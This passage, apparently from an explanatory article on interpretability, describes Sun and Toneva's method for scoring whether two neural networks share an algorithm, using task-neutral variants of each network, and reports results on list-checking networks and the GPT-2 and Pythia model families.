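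Sun and Toneva avoid part of the problem by asking whether two networks use the same algorithm, without trying to identify it. They make variants of each network by changing components that don't affect how it does the task. If the two networks share an algorithm, a variant of one should resemble the other about as often as it resembles the network it was made from. The score is 1 if the two networks can't be distinguished this way and 0 if they always can.

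They tested this on networks that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 networks for each. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm averaged 0.01, so the score also reflects how closely two algorithms are related. On the names task, the average was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family of language models, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two, which agrees with earlier studies of their circuits.

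Sun and Toneva compare activations, as Han and colleagues did, but they use their variants to measure how much activations can differ when the algorithm is the same. To make the variants, researchers must know which components matter in each system and be able to change the others. Nobody can do this with a person's brain, so the test can't yet compare a language model with a human.
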